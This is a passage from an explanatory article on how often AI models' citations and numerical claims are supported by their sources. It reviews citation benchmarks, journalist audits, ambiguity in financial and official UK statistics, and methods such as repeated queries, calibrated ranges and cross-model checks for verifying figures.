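| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly every link worked and most led to a relevant page, but the share of claims the judge found supported ranged from 39% to 77% across the 14 models. The first two columns also poorly predict the third. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks and the second-highest relevance, yet the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, had slightly lower relevance, but its support rate was 21 points higher.

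Newer models were not reliably better either. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several models since, and these results are weak evidence of how those would do.

The test may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. The paper reports how often each model produced a report with valid citations, and all 14 percentages are multiples of one thirtieth (83.3%, 96.7% and so on), which suggests that each model answered only 30 questions.

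### Why the true support rates are probably higher

The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A true statement with the wrong link therefore fails just as an invented one does, so GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% does not mean that more than half of its claims were false.

The rule for matching sentences to links adds more failures. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link. Models and people often cite this way, but a link at the end of a paragraph isn't always meant to cover all of it. If a model opens with a general remark and closes with a statistic and a link, the remark is counted as a failure unless the statistic's source also supports it.

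The judge may not have seen whole pages. For the relevance test, it received only the first 5,000 characters, perhaps two pages of print. The paper doesn't mention this limit for the support test. If it applied there too, any figure beyond that point would have counted as missing, and statistical reports often put their tables at the back.

The judge may also make mistakes. Onweller and colleagues had people review 50–100 of its decisions, but a later study from the same PwC group shows more clearly how such judges go wrong. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judges on a long document in which they had deliberately falsified about 60% of the claims. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all of the crudest, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

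If a judge wrongly rejected 30% of good citations and wrongly accepted 5% of bad ones, a true support rate of 66% would come out as about 48%, close to GPT-5.4's score. The correction is only a rough guide, because the eight judges worked on one artificial document, and a judge may behave differently on ordinary reports.

The pass rate also depends on how partial support is counted. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved questions in biomedicine, audited 4,649 citations that three Chinese models made to real papers. It reports that 37% of the papers supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it. The pass rate is therefore 37% if partial support counts as a failure and 84% if it counts as a pass. A second AI judge put the unsupported share at 11%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a figure that appears only in a paper's results.

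Other benchmarks give higher scores. According to Rao and colleagues, *DeepResearch Bench* found that citation accuracy ranged from 78% (OpenAI's deep research agent) to 94% (Claude with search). Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the scoring method probably explains much of the gap. The best system on *DRACO* (2026), a test with 100 tasks from actual use of the search tool Perplexity, fell in between, scoring 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

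No single number from these tests reliably estimates how often a cited page supports a claim. Even with the most favourable scores, 6–22% of citations don't support the claim, and the reader can't tell which ones by looking at the links.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do by capping their *tool calls*, meaning searches and similar requests to outside programs. The table shows how often the cited page supported the claim.

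| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, although at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every level. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one.

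The direction is believable, but the exact figures are uncertain. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with very few citations, since 61.2% is 30 out of 49 and 58.7% is 27 out of 46. If those are the real counts, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4 also fell unevenly. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, changed little up to 100, and then lost another 20. A model that does more research may also write longer passages between links, which would cause more failures under the matching rule even if it interpreted its sources equally well.

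Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, provide independent evidence that combining sources is the weak point. They studied three open-source deep research systems in which some models search and summarise, others write notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. For each model, they compared a sample of its sentences with the material it had received.

The parts that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the error rate rose from 4% when a model extracted passages from single pages to 62% when it summarised all the results of a search. An AI judge made these assessments too, and agreed with human reviewers on 76% of the 50 sentences they checked.

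Many of the mistakes were bad citations rather than bad facts. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. In the rest, it had supporting material but left out the citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on notes that had none. So when the linked page lacks a number, another page that the system read may well contain it. Before dismissing the number, it is worth searching for it together with the agency's name.

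Asking about one document at a time should also help, though it is no guarantee. In the IMF's experiment, ChatGPT did worst when it had the *World Economic Outlook* loaded, a single but very long document.

### Right answers without support

Google places short generated answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI developer Oumi tested them on SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions. One AI judge decided whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another decided whether the cited sources supported every claim in it.

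In early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 was writing the overviews, about 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported. Accuracy had improved since late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, but support had got worse.

A model can give a correct answer that its cited source doesn't support, because it may have learned the answer in training. Wallat and colleagues (2024), cited by Rao and colleagues, found that up to 57% of the citations in their tests were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model had answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. If Google's model sometimes does this, better recall would raise its accuracy without improving its citations. Oumi did not test this explanation.

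The 39% probably understates how often the sources supported the overviews. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage, and Oumi gave its judge only that passage, so supporting text elsewhere on the page would not have counted. An overview could also count as unsupported because of a side remark, even if the sources supported its answer. Oumi checked the judge by hand on only 25 correct overviews. It also sells the technology behind the judge, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large.

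Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people actually search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. It prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions and checked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. Wrong reference answers would mainly affect the 91% figure, since Oumi judged support by comparing the overviews with their sources. The complaint about unusual questions is harder to dismiss, because difficult trivia may well have worse sources than the questions most people ask.

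### What journalists found

All of these support rates depend on AI judges. The largest test with human judges comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

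The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The sourcing category covers claims that the cited page doesn't support, but also answers with no sources and false statements about where information came from.

As with the deep research agents, one Google product accounts for much of the average. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also tended to attribute claims to a broadcaster, with phrases such as "according to", and then link to a different outlet or to nothing. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The four assistants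 had almost equal rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18–22%, so those with better sourcing were not much more accurate.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for some of the links, which made an answer look well researched but did not support it. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. A long list of sources therefore does not show that a figure is well supported.

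The journalists could recognise errors that an AI judge might miss, but they worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers. The ratings are also old. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), but ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in six months, so these rates can change quickly.

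### Citations for numbers

Most of these tests count claims of every kind, so their results are not error rates for statistics. A model might cite numbers more reliably than other claims, because it can copy them exactly, or less reliably, because one table can contain hundreds of similar numbers, which it could confuse.

In one example from the EBU's study, the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer with two sources, but many of its figures appeared in neither, and SRF's reviewer found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were real. In the same study, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept rising as reports came in, and the assistants often combined articles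 from different dates.

*DataSTORM* (2026) describes a more systematic check of the research system of the same name, which writes reports from large databases and cites a database query for each figure. One of the system's developers compared 50 figures from 18 reports with the results of the cited queries. Of these, 43 matched, 5 did not and 2 were unclear. None of the queries was clearly wrong, so the system fetched suitable data but still misreported about one figure in ten. With only 50 figures, the true rate could easily be 4% or 20%.

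Searching the cited page for the number can't fully automate the third test. *Nomad* (2026), which describes another research system, scores reports in roughly this way, using a program that looks for each number in the sources cited next to it and then in those cited elsewhere in the same section. This quickly finds numbers that appear in none of the sources, but it also accepts mismatched figures, such as a 1.12 that is the death rate for another year or country.

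Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and checked each number against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. A check that only looked for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. Searching a single web page should work better, because most web pages contain far fewer numbers than an agent's files, but the reader still has to check the row, the column heading and the date.

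## Correct numbers that answer a different question

Most checks compare an answer with its source, so they miss figures that match the source but don't answer the question. In one exploratory test, Yadav and colleagues gave models a tool that reported only the return on a single lump sum, and had them answer investors who paid in every month. The tool misled the models in 35 answers, and 31 of those passed a check that every percentage in the answer appeared in the tool's output.

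The researchers chose Indian mutual funds because the price records are public and the products have formal definitions. They could therefore calculate the right answer for every way of reading a question.

### One fund, several correct returns

Suppose an investor asks what the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned. The fund has two plans with the same portfolio. The Regular plan's fees include a commission for the distributor who sold it, while the Direct plan has no distributor. Over the three years to September 2026, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. Over five years, the Direct plan returned 15.67% a year on a lump sum but 13.66% on monthly investments. All four numbers are correct, but the investor's question is too vague to tell which one they need.

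Yadav and colleagues use the term *frame collapse* for an answer that adopts one reading of such a question without establishing it or saying so. Two forms matter when checking a figure. In a *mislabel*, the model attaches the user's words to a number that measures something else, so the answer is false. In a *silent reading*, the answer is true under another interpretation, which the model doesn't mention.

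### A single record with a vague name

In their first study, the researchers gave models data formatted as a lookup tool's output and told them to use any data provided. The output was sometimes a single record with an ambiguous field name and sometimes a labelled list of every candidate figure. For 14 questions, the single record held a different quantity from the one in the question. For those questions, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases with the single record and in 7 of 126 with the labelled list.

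The inflow error described earlier, in which GPT-4.1 reported a change in assets as new money, comes from this study. The model gave 850 billion rupees, but the actual inflow was 293 billion.

Another mislabeled figure reversed a conclusion. The models were asked whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten India's Nifty 50 share index. All nine answers were yes, because the funds had returned 8.2% and the index's return was recorded as 7.6%. But the 7.6% excluded dividends. With dividends reinvested, as India's regulator requires for this comparison, the index returned 8.9%, so the funds had underperformed it.

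The difference between the 96 and the 7 could come from good labels or from the presence of the right figure, which the labelled data contained and the single record did not. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested three small models on the single record with accurate field names. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 where the record was about a different company, fund, plan or method, but only from 59 to 57 out of 72 where it held a measure closely related to the requested one. Even with a field name that meant "change in assets", the small models called the number an inflow in all nine answers. This split between the two kinds of record is exploratory, but it suggests that models have the most trouble distinguishing a statistic from its closest relatives, which are also the substitutions a reader is least likely to notice.

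OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the other seven models tested. It was wrong in 38 of 126 answers (30%), and in the other 88 it pointed out the gap or asked the user what they meant. The other models were wrong in 69–90% of their answers. They included Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a recent model is not necessarily reliable on this test. Even when questions were precisely worded, GPT-6.1 Sol mislabelled the figure in 10 of 42 answers.

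### Column order and missing facts

The second study gave eleven newer models the real records of ten funds, with both plans labelled. When the question didn't specify a plan, most models listed both returns. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both, the first return listed came from the first column of the table, and swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. These answers leave nothing out, but an analyst who copies only the first number will usually get the return for whichever plan was in the table's first column. The researchers did not test whether readers copy only the first number.

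Some models still answered without saying which reading they had used. Five of the eleven models gave 140 of these 149 answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave none among the answers on which both AI coders agreed, but those two models were also the coders. If every disagreement between them on answers that used tools counted as a failure to state the reading, their rates could be as high as 10% and 30%, respectively. In all 81 cases where a model chose between a lump sum and monthly payments without saying so, it chose the lump sum, even though the investor had written "I have been investing".

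In the third study, models acted as agents that could look up an investor's records before calculating the proceeds of a sale. One investor lived outside India, so the fund had to withhold tax. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely checked where the investor lived, and when it missed this fact, it overstated the payment by 16,484 rupees. The correct amount was 536,350 rupees. When the researchers removed residency from the records, the model gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the information was missing. Requiring the model to look up residency worked in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 when a tool's description only mentioned it.

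A model may look up a fact and then fail to use it. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found every time that the investor lived abroad, but in 14 of them it still repeated the figure for a resident. GPT-4.1, whose training ended before India changed its tax on investment gains in July 2024, applied the old rule until the researchers supplied the new one. The researchers had picked these two models because both had failed in earlier trials. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts unprompted and got both test cases right in all 20 runs.

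None of these counts is an error rate for ordinary use. Yadav and colleagues write that they show "how these failures arise, not how often". They built the single records to be ambiguous, used made-up figures for some of the funds, and did not measure how often real users leave these details out. AI models did most of the scoring, but a person with financial training rescored 50 answers from the first study and largely agreed on which were wrong.

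### What an AI judge needed

Many developers use a second model to check answers, so the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the 162 answers that the first three models had based on a single record. In some versions of the test, they told the judge what the user meant. In some, they also gave it the data, with or without a *data dictionary*, a neutral note on what each field measures.

| Judge knew what the user meant | Material supplied | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers accepted (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
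|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question only | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Question and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

The data alone hardly helped the judge identify mislabels, and it accepted more wrong answers with the data than without. The number appeared in the data under a name that seemed to fit, which had also misled the models that wrote the answers. The dictionary did help the judge identify mislabels, but it also led to more false alarms.

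In practice a judge doesn't know what the user had in mind, so the last row is the realistic one. There the judge accepted 42 wrong answers, all to vague questions, and none of the 26 wrong answers to precise questions. A lump-sum return answers a vague question about "the return", and checking can't show that the user wanted something else. For official statistics, the notes under a table serve the same purpose as the dictionary, but they help only someone who has decided what to look for.

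### Unemployment, crime and poverty

In policy statistics, as with the fund returns, one everyday word covers several official measures. Three British examples show how far apart these measures can be.

**Unemployment.** In the Labour Force Survey, the ONS counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the last four weeks and can start within two. The Claimant Count covers people who receive a benefit mainly because they are unemployed. According to an older ONS methods note, the Claimant Count "does not attempt to measure unemployment". A student looking for work may be unemployed but usually can't claim the benefit, and a part-time worker with very low earnings may be able to claim it without being unemployed.

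Both measures are nevertheless called unemployment rates. CME Group's *GB: Labour Market Report*, a summary of one release from late 2025, lists a "Claimant Count Unemployment Rate" of 4.4% and an "ILO Unemployment Rate" of 5.1%, which is the survey measure. A model that fetched this page could copy either figure. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In April 2026, the ONS reported that unemployment had been rising while the Claimant Count fell, partly because a change in benefit rules had added about 120,000 claimants in summer 2024 and the count was gradually coming back down. A forecaster who mistook the Claimant Count for the survey measure would have started from a falling trend instead of a rising one.

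**Crime.** The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people about crimes against them, including those they never reported. Police figures cover only offences that the police learned of and recorded. For the year to March 2017, the survey showed a 7% fall, excluding fraud and computer misuse, while police figures showed a 10% rise, according to The Crime Prevention Website's *Crime in England and Wales year ending March 2017*. Newspapers later that year reported a 13% increase in crime, but this was the increase in police-recorded crime, as Bell (2017) explained in *Crime*, a post on the ONS blog. Police figures can rise because recording improves, even if crime stays the same. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, considers them a better guide to police activity than to crime trends.

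The right source depends on the offence, so an analyst has to settle on the offence first. The survey can't measure homicide, since it relies on interviews with victims, and its headline estimates leave out sexual offences, as OSR's *Crime level statistics* explains. The ONS prefers the survey for long-term trends in theft, fraud and violence, but police data for homicide, robbery and offences with weapons.

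**Poverty.** A British household has a relative low income if its income, adjusted for its size and make-up, is below 60% of that year's median. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates this before and after subtracting housing costs such as rent and mortgage interest. DWP's *Households Below Average Income* (2026) gives these rates for the financial year ending in March 2025:

| Group | Before housing costs | After housing costs |
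|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16% | 20% |
| Children | 21% | 27% |
| Working-age adults | 14% | 19% |
| Pensioners | 16% | 14% |

Before housing costs, pensioners have a slightly higher poverty rate than working-age adults, although the gap is within the survey's margin of error. After housing costs, their rate is clearly lower. Someone deciding which group needs more help could choose either one using correct figures.

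A page's title often doesn't show which measure it uses. ONS's *Children in relative poverty* (2026) covers children under 16, before housing costs, while the Welsh Government's *Relative income poverty* gives figures only after housing costs. The publication date matters too, because figures for the same period can be revised, as GDP is after its first release. In 2026 the DWP replaced survey answers about benefits with official records. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, calculated that this lowered the estimate of children in poverty in 2023–24 from 4.5 million to 4.0 million. A model that learned from older reports may still give the higher number and cite a genuine source for it.

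### Write the specification first

The remedy is to write down exactly what the figure should measure before asking for it, because once a plausible number appears, it is easy to assume that it measures what was wanted.

| Question as people usually ask it | Specification | A real figure that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| What is UK unemployment? | Survey unemployment as a share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work, UK, July to September 2026, first release | 4.9%, the same rate for May to July |
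| Is robbery rising? | Robberies recorded by the police, England and Wales, year to June 2026 compared with the year before | The Crime Survey's estimate of robberies |
| How many children are in poverty? | Share of children in relative low income after housing costs, UK, year to March 2025, DWP release of March 2026 | 21%, the rate before housing costs |

The rate that fits the first row is 4.6%, from EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026).

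Yadav and colleagues offer a sensible limit on how much to specify. A detail matters if changing it would move the answer by more than the error the analyst can tolerate. For child poverty, the treatment of housing costs is such a detail. An analyst who doesn't know which details matter can read the statistical office's glossary, or ask the model to list the measures that share the name and then confirm the list.

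A precise question helps a model choose among the figures it has, but doesn't help if the right figure is missing. Rewriting the questions to name the exact field needed only reduced the number of wrong answers from 131 to 130 out of 558. When the same models were given labelled data that included the right figure, they answered 64 of 66 precise questions correctly.

The analyst should require the model to state who and what a figure counts, the place and period it covers, and the table and release it comes from. Yadav and colleagues recommend labelling every figure this way but did not test the method. The label can also be wrong, because the model may simply repeat the words of the question.

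A related instruction did reduce errors. When the researchers told one small model to write out what the question required and what each field measured before answering, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. But its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to zero, and it asked the user for clarification in 33 cases. An analyst checking a single figure can easily answer one extra question, but in an automated system the interruptions would add up.

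The analyst then has to compare both the specification and the model's stated definition with the notes to the original table. Suppose the analyst asks for child poverty after housing costs, and the model replies "21%, after housing costs". The reply matches the request, and 21% is in the DWP's report. Only the table's heading shows that 21% is the rate before housing costs and 27% the rate after. The row needs checking as carefully as the heading, because many of the lookup errors in *TABVERSE* (2026), a test of how well models read tables, were believable numbers from the right column but the wrong row.

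## Asking the model to check itself: repeats, ranges and second opinions

Reading the notes to an official table takes time, so many analysts go back to the model first. They can repeat the question, ask for a range, ask a second model, check whether related figures are consistent, or paste in a page and ask whether it supports the number. Each check takes a minute or two, and most are better at exposing errors than at confirming that a figure is correct.

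### Asking again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model has learned a figure well, nearly every answer repeats it. The answers vary when it has learned only what such figures usually look like, and at most one of the values can be right. The changing answers in the Market Research Society's test were a useful warning that the figures might be unreliable.

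Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence, because a model can learn a wrong number as well as a right one. If its training text mostly gives an outdated total, such as Waymo's 127 million miles, the model may repeat that total every time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, five times each, and its first answer is right for 60 of them. It gives the same answer each time for 54 of those 60 and for 14 of the 40 it gets wrong. Of the 32 answers that vary, 26 (81%) are wrong, compared with 14 (21%) of the 68 that stay the same. Repeating the questions therefore helps an analyst find likely errors, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

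Real results can be worse than this invented example. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that graduate students had collected by asking OpenAI's models hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, with ten repeats, the figure was 36%. The questions had only four options, which makes agreement easier than for an open-ended number, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

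The problem also occurs when models aren't given options to choose from. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions 15 times each. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many that stayed the same. So as models improve, repeating a question may reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors.

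In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate an unnamed company's average share price in 2024 from its earlier prices. The 30 answers had a median of $145 and a standard deviation of less than $7, but the true average was $184.63. Every answer was too low, so averaging them did not reduce the error.

Each repeat should go in a new conversation, and two or three are enough to expose a wild guess.

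### Asking for a range

Asking for a range adds only a few words to the question. If a model's 95% ranges were well calibrated, about 95 out of 100 would contain the true value.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models' confidence ranges with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, so a model only has to get the order of magnitude right. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

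Epstein and colleagues explain this plateau with what they call a *perception tunnel*. They suggest that on each attempt the model behaves as if it had only a random slice of the probability distribution it has inferred, without the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range drawn from it covers 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, and even a 100% range would cover only 65%. The idea fits the plateau, but the paper introduces it as an assumption. A model that imitated the narrow ranges people tend to write might produce a similar pattern.

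FermiEval used small models that are now old, but newer and larger ones have the same fault. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Brenne and Meske asked for ranges on eight estimation tasks.

| Model | Range requested | How often it contained the true value | Test |
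|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 74% | Brenne and Meske |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 66% | Brenne and Meske |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 54% | Brenne and Meske |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% | Hobor and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20% | Hobor and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 10% | Hobor and colleagues |

Giving the models in the Hobor test more time to reason widened their ranges but did not reliably make them more accurate. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the very low figures, because at least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey usually covers only sampling error, and sampling error is tiny in a large survey. An analyst should ask instead for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure.

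A method called *conformal prediction* can correct the ranges if the analyst has similar questions with known answers. For example, a team might have 19 regional unemployment rates from official tables and want reliable 90% ranges for other regions.

1. Ask the model for a 90% range for each of the 19 known rates.
2. Score each range by how far the true rate lies outside it. If the range is 4.0–5.0% and the truth is 5.6%, the score is 0.6. If the truth is inside, the score is negative: a true rate of 4.8% is 0.2 from the nearer end, so it scores −0.2.
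3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number 0.90 × (19 + 1) = 18. Say it is 1.1 percentage points.
4. Widen every new range by 1.1 points at both ends, so that 6.0–7.0% becomes 4.9–8.1%.

This works because the score of a new region of the same kind, ranked with the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th. A 99% range needs at least 99 known answers. In FermiEval, the correction brought the coverage of the 99% ranges to almost exactly 99%.

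Adding a fixed amount to every range makes no sense if some figures are percentages and others are salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's range and used the results to stretch new ranges in proportion. Their corrected ranges came close to 95% coverage in most cases. The guarantee holds only on average and only for questions like those with known answers, so ranges corrected using British regions may still be too narrow for Nigerian states.

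An analyst who doesn't have known answers to test against can still compare the widths of the ranges a model gives. In Brenne and Meske's test, wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. They note that this may only show that some tasks were harder than others, but knowing which figures are harder would still help an analyst with time to check only three out of ten.

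### Asking a second model

If two people independently give the same six-digit number, it is probably right, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and their errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on another, against 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models.

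How much should a matching answer raise an analyst's confidence? If each model is wrong with probability *e* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

probability that both are wrong = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

This is a special case of a formula used for pairs of models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). If two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong in 0.09 + 0.084 = 17.4% of cases and both are right in 57.4%. If they give the same wrong number in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they match on a false figure 10.4% of the time. The probability that a matching figure is right is then 57.4 / (57.4 + 10.4), or 85%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

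| Assumption about the errors | Each model right 70% of the time | Each model right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same wrong number 5% of the time | 99% | 79% |
| Correlated, same wrong number 20% of the time | 94% | 60% |
| Correlated, same wrong number 60% of the time | 85% | 34% |

The figures in the right-hand column are close to the best scores on Nigerian statistics in NaijaFacts. In the worst case in that column, a second model's agreement raises confidence only from 30% to 34%.

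That worst case is probably too pessimistic for most statistics, because the 60% comes from questions with only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and found much less overlap. When one Qwen model repeated an error every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. The middle row is closer to that result. But overlap should be high for an old figure that many websites still carry, and two chatbots that search the web may have found the same page.

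More models add little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate but independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so the models may share fewer errors on factual questions. Still, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar limit to voting in a test of legal knowledge. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

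It makes sense to choose the second model for its accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. They measured this from the models' internal activity, so the result may not apply exactly to written answers.

If the two models disagree, at least one figure is wrong or the figures have different specifications, so it is worth asking each model what specification it used.

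### Checking that the numbers fit together

A rate multiplied by its exposure, such as miles driven, should give the count. NHTSA's 16,750 deaths and its rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles imply about 1.64 trillion miles of driving in the first half of 2026. If a model gives the same death count and rate but a mileage of 3.3 trillion, the three figures are inconsistent, and the factor of two suggests that the mileage covers a whole year. This check takes seconds and catches most errors in units or time period.

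A model's figures for the parts of an area should also add up to its figure for the whole. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, tested this on census tracts, small areas that the US Census Bureau divides into block groups. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 for the population of each of 30 tracts around Chicago and, in separate queries, of each of the 89 block groups inside them. The block groups' total typically differed from the model's figure for the tract by 12% to 13%. Random variation between answers would account for only about 5% or 6%.

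A larger study of 300 tracts included 60 that contain only one block group, so the tract and the block group are the same piece of land. Three OpenAI models still gave a population 17–29% lower when the question called it a block group. The models appear to pull each estimate towards the typical size for its label. This also explains why the totals were 24–44% too high in tracts with six or seven block groups, because the estimate for each small block group was pulled up towards the average and the excesses added up.

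If two totals that should match differ, at least one must be wrong, but both can be wrong even when they match. GPT-6.1 Sol's two totals for one Chicago tract agreed to within about 4%, yet both were about 40% below the census count. A mismatch also doesn't always mean a large error. With a 10% threshold, the check caught nine of the ten tracts where Grok 4.7 was more than 20% off, but it flagged more than half of all the tracts.

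Agreement between figures is informative only if they come from separate questions. When the researchers asked for a tract and its block groups together, the numbers added up almost perfectly because the models chose a total and divided it, so the agreement was not evidence of accuracy. The block-group figures also usually became less accurate. Similarly, a rate that a model has calculated from its own count and mileage will match them just as closely.

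If no official figure exists, adding up the model's answers for the parts may give a better estimate than asking it for the total. In the larger study, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers for tract populations were typically off by a factor of 1.20, and averaging 12 of them barely helped. Adding up its block-group answers reduced the factor to 1.14.

### Asking whether a page supports the figure

An analyst who has the source can paste it in and ask the model whether it supports the number. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested how well models do this with real claims from fact-checking sites. They altered the numbers in true claims and gave the models each claim with its evidence. The table shows how often two of the models rejected the claim.

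| Change to the number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
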